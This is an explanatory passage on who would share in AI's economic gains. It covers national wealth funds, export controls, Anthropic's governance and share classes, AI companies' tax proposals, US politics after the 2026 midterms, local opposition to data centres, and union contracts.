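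China's state already owns a great deal of capital. Piketty, Yang and Zucman estimate that it held about 30 per cent of national wealth in 2015. This has not made ordinary people secure. A typical rural pensioner receives only a little over 200 yuan ($30) a month. As in Alaska, people receive a dividend from state-owned capital only if the government decides to pay one.

*分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (2026) argues that countries at the frontier of AI mainly lack the will to share the gains, while countries with little AI of their own need a share of profits made elsewhere. The commentary, by a group from the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, appeared in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经. It proposes free basic services, a cash dividend for every citizen and a public fund that owns AI companies and their suppliers. The proposal is not government policy.

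### Energy, chips and grid connections

Countries without leading AI companies can still own something those companies need, such as energy. American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states for their energy rather than their workers. Gulf governments have also bought stakes in AI companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic.

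A few Gulf states are rich enough to support their citizens without anyone working. Outside estimates put Kuwait's sovereign fund at around $1 trillion, or more than $600,000 for each of its roughly 1.5 million citizens. But the region's many foreign workers have no claim on these funds. If robots replaced these workers, the Gulf would keep its income, and families in India, Pakistan and the Philippines would bear much of the loss.

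In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then the South Korean president's policy chief, suggested using the extra tax revenue from the AI boom to pay every citizen an "AI dividend". 凤凰网's overview objects that leading AI companies make little or no profit to tax. This is a serious problem for a country that relies on taxing companies like OpenAI, but less of one for South Korea, whose memory chipmakers earn enormous profits when demand is high.

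South Korea's bigger problem is that those profits can disappear. SK Hynix, one of its two main memory-chip makers, made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and a profit of 23.5 trillion won the next year. A dividend paid from excess revenue would stop in a slump unless the government had put some of the money from good years into a fund.

A regular dividend would help young people in particular. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) expect the shift of income towards capital to favour older households that own assets over younger ones that depend on wages.

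Britain has excellent AI researchers but owns relatively little of what they produce. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its profits belong to the shareholders of an American company. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company. He notes that Microsoft is among the companies offered grid connections as late as 2033, so faster access to electricity would be valuable to them.

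The government could ask a company for shares in return for an earlier connection, but only up to what the connection was worth to it. A company that valued the connection at £200 million would refuse to hand over shares worth £300 million and might build in Norway instead. The fund could still have political value. In a May poll by King's College London that Byrne cites, 65 per cent of the public thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly.

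### Welfare states with few AI owners

Unlike the United States, European Union countries would not have to build a system for supporting people without wages, because they already spend more than a quarter of their combined GDP on pensions, health care and other social protection. But they own little of the AI industry, apart from a few companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Much of the money for their benefits comes from wages, so if AI replaced workers, that funding would shrink, while many of the new profits would go to American shareholders.

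European countries differ in how much their pensions depend on wages. Dutch pension funds hold assets worth about one and a half times the country's yearly output, many of them foreign shares, so Dutch workers already own a small part of companies like Nvidia. Germany pays state pensions mainly from current workers' contributions. Both countries look after their pensioners well today, but Dutch pensions are much better protected against a fall in wages.

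Low-income countries have neither the assets nor the welfare state. The International Labour Organization estimates that 52 per cent of the world's people had at least one form of social protection in 2023, but fewer than 10 per cent of people in low-income countries did. Governments there spend less than 1 per cent of GDP on social protection, excluding health care.

AI could make it easier to deliver support. In 2020 Togo used mobile phone records and machine learning to find poor people and sent them cash by phone. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that digital platforms also record earnings that used to be hard to tax, such as taxi fares.

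But better administration does not create money to share. In a country that produces $900 per person a year, dividing 20 per cent of output equally would give each person about 50 cents a day. Kalash warns in *The Abundance Paradox* that rich states may be able to sustain redistribution while poorer ones become more dependent on foreign AI companies.

### Export controls

Some countries can't buy AI capital even if they have the money. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported the same month that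 Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

The rule also limits what other countries can do with chips they own. For example, the American government can influence whether a Malaysian data-centre company serves Chinese customers. The Gulf states also need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

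The same powers can cut off access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An interruption of less than three weeks could be disastrous for a company that no longer has human staff, though it is only a nuisance for one that can hand the work back to people.

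Countries can reduce their dependence on American AI companies by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best ones are Chinese. China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Downloaded models still need chips, so countries that use them would still depend on the companies and governments that control the hardware.

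### Sharing the gains across borders

Transferring 1 per cent of high-income countries' output to people in low-income countries would roughly double their income. High-income countries produce roughly $70 trillion a year, and about 700 million people live in low-income countries, so each person would receive about $1,000 a year. If AI doubled output in high-income countries, the same share would give each person about $2,000 a year.

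Korinek and Stiglitz propose dividing each multinational's profits between countries according to a formula, so that countries can tax more of the business that technology companies do within their borders. They also challenge supporters of a universal basic income to extend it to every citizen of the world. The Pangoal researchers suggest paying poorer countries for the data their people contribute to AI systems.

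Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and others in which countries would agree to cap the production of robots and AI computing power. Companies would have to buy tradable permits, and the revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend". If the agreement allocated permits to countries by population, poor countries could earn money by selling theirs. The countries with the most robots would pay the most and so have the strongest reason to refuse to join.

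No government has to take part in international redistribution. An international tax needs the consent of the countries where the companies are based and their owners live, and politicians there answer to their own voters. Trammell and Patel expect international redistribution to become more valuable than it is today but call the hope for it "even more utopian" than a global tax on capital. The record of foreign aid supports their doubt. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid. In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33 per cent on average, and only four met the target.

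Korinek and Stiglitz see some hope because countries are still writing the rules for AI, and rich countries have an interest in avoiding a backlash against globalisation. Countries do send money abroad when they want something in return. In 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state with a few tens of thousands of people, began paying its resident citizens about $200 every three months. 凤凰网's overview calls this the world's first national basic income. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States finances under a treaty, partly as compensation for nuclear tests. The treaty also gives the American military exclusive access to the islands, where it runs a missile test site.

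Few poor countries have anything comparable to offer. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, can at least restrict supply, as it did by introducing export quotas in October 2025. A country that mainly sold cheap labour would have nothing to withhold once foreign companies no longer needed its workers.

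## Who is deciding the terms now

The Congo can bargain over cobalt because it can withhold some of it. In the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, influence over the economic transition likewise depends on who can withhold something. Those who control the companies can withhold models and shares, the federal government can refuse export permission, a county can refuse a building permit, and workers can strike. The federal government can also impose a tax.

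### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic had to describe its governance in detail before it could sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
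| F (one share) | A holding company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own about 10 per cent of the company. If they keep their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares, they will own about 2 per cent and still have 50.1 per cent of the votes. They lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, their special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so the public's votes matter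 mainly when the founders are divided.

The trust is the main check on the founders because it elects a majority of the board. Its current trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and the charity executive Neil Buddy Shah. None answers to voters or workers, and under rules Anthropic published in 2023, trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

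Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A clerk who loses a job to Claude might count as one of those people. But Delaware law, which governs the company, lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty.

Under this structure, a public fund that acquired half of Anthropic's Class A shares would have only about 25 per cent of the votes. A plan that only distributed shares would therefore give people income but leave the decisions with the founders. Senator Sanders's bill would get around this by giving the government seats on the board.

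Anthropic's financial commitments limit how freely its founders can use their votes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is about three times the $141 billion it has raised from investors, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic needs its revenue to grow quickly to pay for these leases, so slowing deployment would be very expensive even if all seven founders wanted to. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does.

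Concentrated control is normal among large technology companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent at Meta. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

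### What the companies propose

Google has no official plan for an economy without enough work, but two of its economists, Jacobs and Imas, evaluated eleven policies for such an economy in July. Their essay now appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started to publish ideas about a world with very advanced AI. The institute's interests include giving everyone a stake in growth from AI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The institute warns readers not to treat its essays as Google's official view, so the evaluation does not commit the company to any of the policies.

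Jacobs and Imas judge each policy in four ways:

- Agency and democratic empowerment: whether people keep a say in their own lives and in politics.
- Welfare and resilience: how well the policy protects living standards.
- Durability across scenarios: whether it would still work if AI proved more or less disruptive than expected.
- Feasibility and implementation: whether a government could actually introduce and run it.

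A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. Wage insurance is fairly easy to introduce, but it is useless to someone who cannot find a new job. A basic income works whether or not there are jobs, but it is expensive to start while most people still have wages. Owning shares might give people more agency than receiving cash, but not if the shares give them as little influence as Anthropic's do.

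In a longer paper with the same title, Jacobs and Imas assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs labour. They use an automated multi-agent system, so the results are structured judgements, not measurements of what happened when governments tried the policies. They recommend a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

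A negative income tax pays people whose income is low and taxes those whose income is higher. If the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and takes 40 per cent of their earnings, someone who earns nothing receives $12,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $4,000, and someone who earns $50,000 pays $8,000. This scheme has the same effect as a basic income of $12,000 combined with a flat tax of 40 per cent.

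A negative income tax suits an uncertain future because payments rise automatically when people lose their wages. But the revenue falls at the same time. If 100 people each earn $50,000, the scheme collects $800,000 from them. If 40 of them lose their jobs, the other 60 pay $480,000, which is exactly what the 40 receive. If any more lose their jobs, the scheme needs another source of money, and its design doesn't settle whom to tax for it.

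City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'* reports that OpenAI's 13 pages of proposals from April include a tax on automated labour. The tax would matter most to governments that rely on taxing wages, such as Britain's, which gets almost half of its revenue from income tax and national insurance and only about 11 per cent from corporation tax. It could hurt OpenAI by making its products more expensive to use. If an employer could replace a clerk paid $40,000 with an OpenAI system priced at $30,000, a $5,000 tax would not save the clerk's job, but with a $15,000 tax OpenAI would lose the sale unless it cut its price.

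Knight quotes Amodei's suggestion that taxes "on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income. Like Anthropic, Amodei reserves such measures for a large and lasting loss of work.

### What would cost the companies most

At November's offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion and each founder's shares about $20 billion. These figures make it possible to compare some of the proposals.

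| Measure | Cost to Anthropic or its shareholders |
|---|---|
| Negative income tax | No special charge on AI companies |
| Capital gains tax 10 percentage points higher | About $2 billion for a founder who sold everything, or $400 million for one who gave away 80% first |
| Anthropic's own fund | About $70 billion in shares, which the company still controls |
| Sanders's bill | About $700 billion in shares, and seats on the board |

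The AI companies have mostly supported measures that spread the cost across all taxpayers, start only once unemployment is high, or leave the companies in control. OpenAI's proposed tax on automated labour could be an exception, depending on the rate. Others have proposed the measures that would cost the companies most. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, has proposed a tax on tokens and estimates that a 35 per cent rate could raise up to $600 billion by 2030, according to 凤凰网's overview.

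Companies also back cheap measures that may not work. Anthropic is a partner in RAISE US, a retraining initiative that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June. They hope to raise $1 billion, or about $6 for each American worker. According to 凤凰网's overview, Anthropic published a paper in August acknowledging that large government training programmes have not produced lasting gains in employment or income.

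None of this proves bad faith. A company that voluntarily paid a heavy tax would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did not, so even sincere executives have reason to wait for a law. But they also have the money to influence which laws Congress passes.

### The president and public stakes

凤凰网 reports that in June, President Trump said he supported government ownership of shares in technology companies because it would make the public very rich. Sanders introduced his bill the same month. The overview describes the two positions as a first handshake between the American left and right.

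The Trump administration's deals with companies differ sharply from what Sanders proposes. In August 2025 it took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Intel had already been awarded. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Citizens received nothing directly, and Intel had suspended its dividend the year before. In June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the administration obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. That gave the government control but no share of the profits. Sanders wants the government to have both, and he wants it to take half of each large AI company without offering anything in return.

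These deals happened because the companies needed something, such as grants or permission for a takeover. AI companies also need export licences and government contracts. In June, the Commerce Department used its power over market access to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but it acted for national security and did not demand money or shares for the public.

The Sanders bill has not become law, but it may have influenced the bargaining. Four months after he released it, Anthropic announced its 5 per cent fund. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) describes the announcement in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI. Within hours, Musk said he would give every child in the United States a share in SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI. Nobody can show that the bill caused either promise, but both came when politicians were asking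 for much more.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), a commentary from a conservative think tank, attributes the win partly to their focus on affordability and the economy, which a survey just before the election found were voters' most important issues. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters want public ownership of AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely than before.

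Democrats will be able to choose which bills come to a vote and call executives to testify. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas. Even without new laws, subpoenas could force companies to reveal how many jobs their customers are replacing with AI.

Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A tax on AI companies would have to start in the House of Representatives, because the Constitution requires all revenue bills to begin there. Shareholders would probably challenge a compulsory transfer of stock in court. The outcome of such a case is uncertain, because in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress can tax gains on assets that owners have not sold.

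Public stakes might have a better chance than basic income, because Trump has endorsed the principle. The AEI commentary argues that a basic income makes people dependent, but conservatives are divided. AEI's own Charles Murray has long wanted to replace existing welfare programmes with cash payments. State legislators can act without the president. In January 2026, Democrats in New York proposed a 2 per cent surcharge on certain companies that lay people off because of AI, to fund retraining or unemployment insurance.

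### Opposition to data centres

A data centre needs land, water and a grid connection in a particular place, so local residents can obstruct it. Byrne describes opposition spreading across the United States in the summer of 2026. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, and in August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a pause on approvals. Byrne cites analysts at the think tank Third Way, who attribute the opposition less to feelings about AI than to distrust of large corporations and government.

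Local opposition had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch. Most were only delayed, and a company that loses in one place can try another. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer pursued it on land outside the city.

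A town deciding whether to approve a data centre can bargain for lower electricity bills, less water use or more local tax revenue, but not for a national dividend. People in other states who lose their jobs to the models running in that data centre have no say in the town's decision. A state as large as Texas has more leverage, as long as companies cannot easily build elsewhere.

### Ballot measures and union contracts

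Voters in some US states can pass taxes themselves. In November 2022, 52 per cent of Massachusetts voters approved an extra 4 per cent tax on income above $1 million a year. In the same month, about 58 per cent of Californians rejected an extra tax on incomes above $2 million, which would mostly have paid for electric vehicles. In 2024, 64 per cent of voters in Washington state chose to keep a 7 per cent tax on large capital gains. These votes show that a majority will sometimes tax the rich, though support may depend on what the money is for. All three measures targeted income, so they would not reach an AI fortune whose owner never sold any shares.

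Unions have won some of the few promises that workers can enforce. The American dockworkers' contract, which limits automation, runs until September 2030. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with large casino companies give workers $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. Someone with 15 years of service would get $30,000, which might pay for a year of retraining but would not support them if they never worked again.

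Most workers have no such contract. In 2024 only 5.9 per cent of American private-sector employees belonged to a union. The young people who seem to be losing most from AI so far are also hard to organise, because graduates without jobs cannot strike.

Employees without a union can still slow the adoption of AI by refusing to use it. Byrne thinks how fast Britain adopts AI will depend largely on whether workers embrace it. A parliamentary committee heard that only a quarter of British businesses were using AI in late 2025.

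### What the public wants

In the King's College London poll that Byrne cites, 69 per cent of the British public were worried about the economic effects of AI-related job losses, and 51 per cent expected AI to increase inequality and social polarisation. People who expect to lose do not necessarily favour any particular remedy. The Americans in the poll that Bruenig cites preferred government-created jobs to direct income support, whereas AI companies and their economists mostly propose income support as the main answer if work disappears. A politician who followed the polls would offer public jobs in care or teaching before a basic income.

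### Which promises are binding

Many of the commitments that people cite as signs of a new economic settlement are only announcements.

| Measure | Status | What could end or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' control of Anthropic | In force | Fewer than three founders left in the holding company for 90 days |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Holds shares, but owes nobody a payment | Decisions by its managers about how to use the shares |
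| Founders' pledge to give away 80% | Not legally binding | The founders can withdraw it |
| Musk's share for every child | Public statement | Musk can change his mind |
| OpenAI's tax on automated labour | Proposal | Congress would have to pass it |
| Sanders's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Lapses in January 2027 |
| "Trump accounts" for children | Law since July 2025 | Congress can repeal it |
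| Texas pause on data centres | Ordered in August 2026 | The governor can lift it |
| Dockworkers' limits on automation | Binding contract | Expires in September 2030 |

For now, a small number of founders and executives have the most influence over how companies deploy AI, and some of them may soon own only a tiny part of what they control. No American law yet gives the public a large share of AI's profits, which supports the view that the owners of capital will prevail, but owning shares does not always bring control. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes, and ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

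The federal government is potentially stronger than any of them, since it can tax a company, block its exports or take a stake in it. So far it has done little to use this power to provide income for the public. The "Trump accounts" are the main exception, though a small one.

Organised voters and workers have blocked some building projects, limited automation in a few industries and made AI companies nervous enough to promise shares. They have not won a general right to income from AI. That would require a law, which Trump would have to sign or Congress would have to pass over his veto. The founders' control of Anthropic has no fixed end date and could continue after the next president takes office in January 2029.
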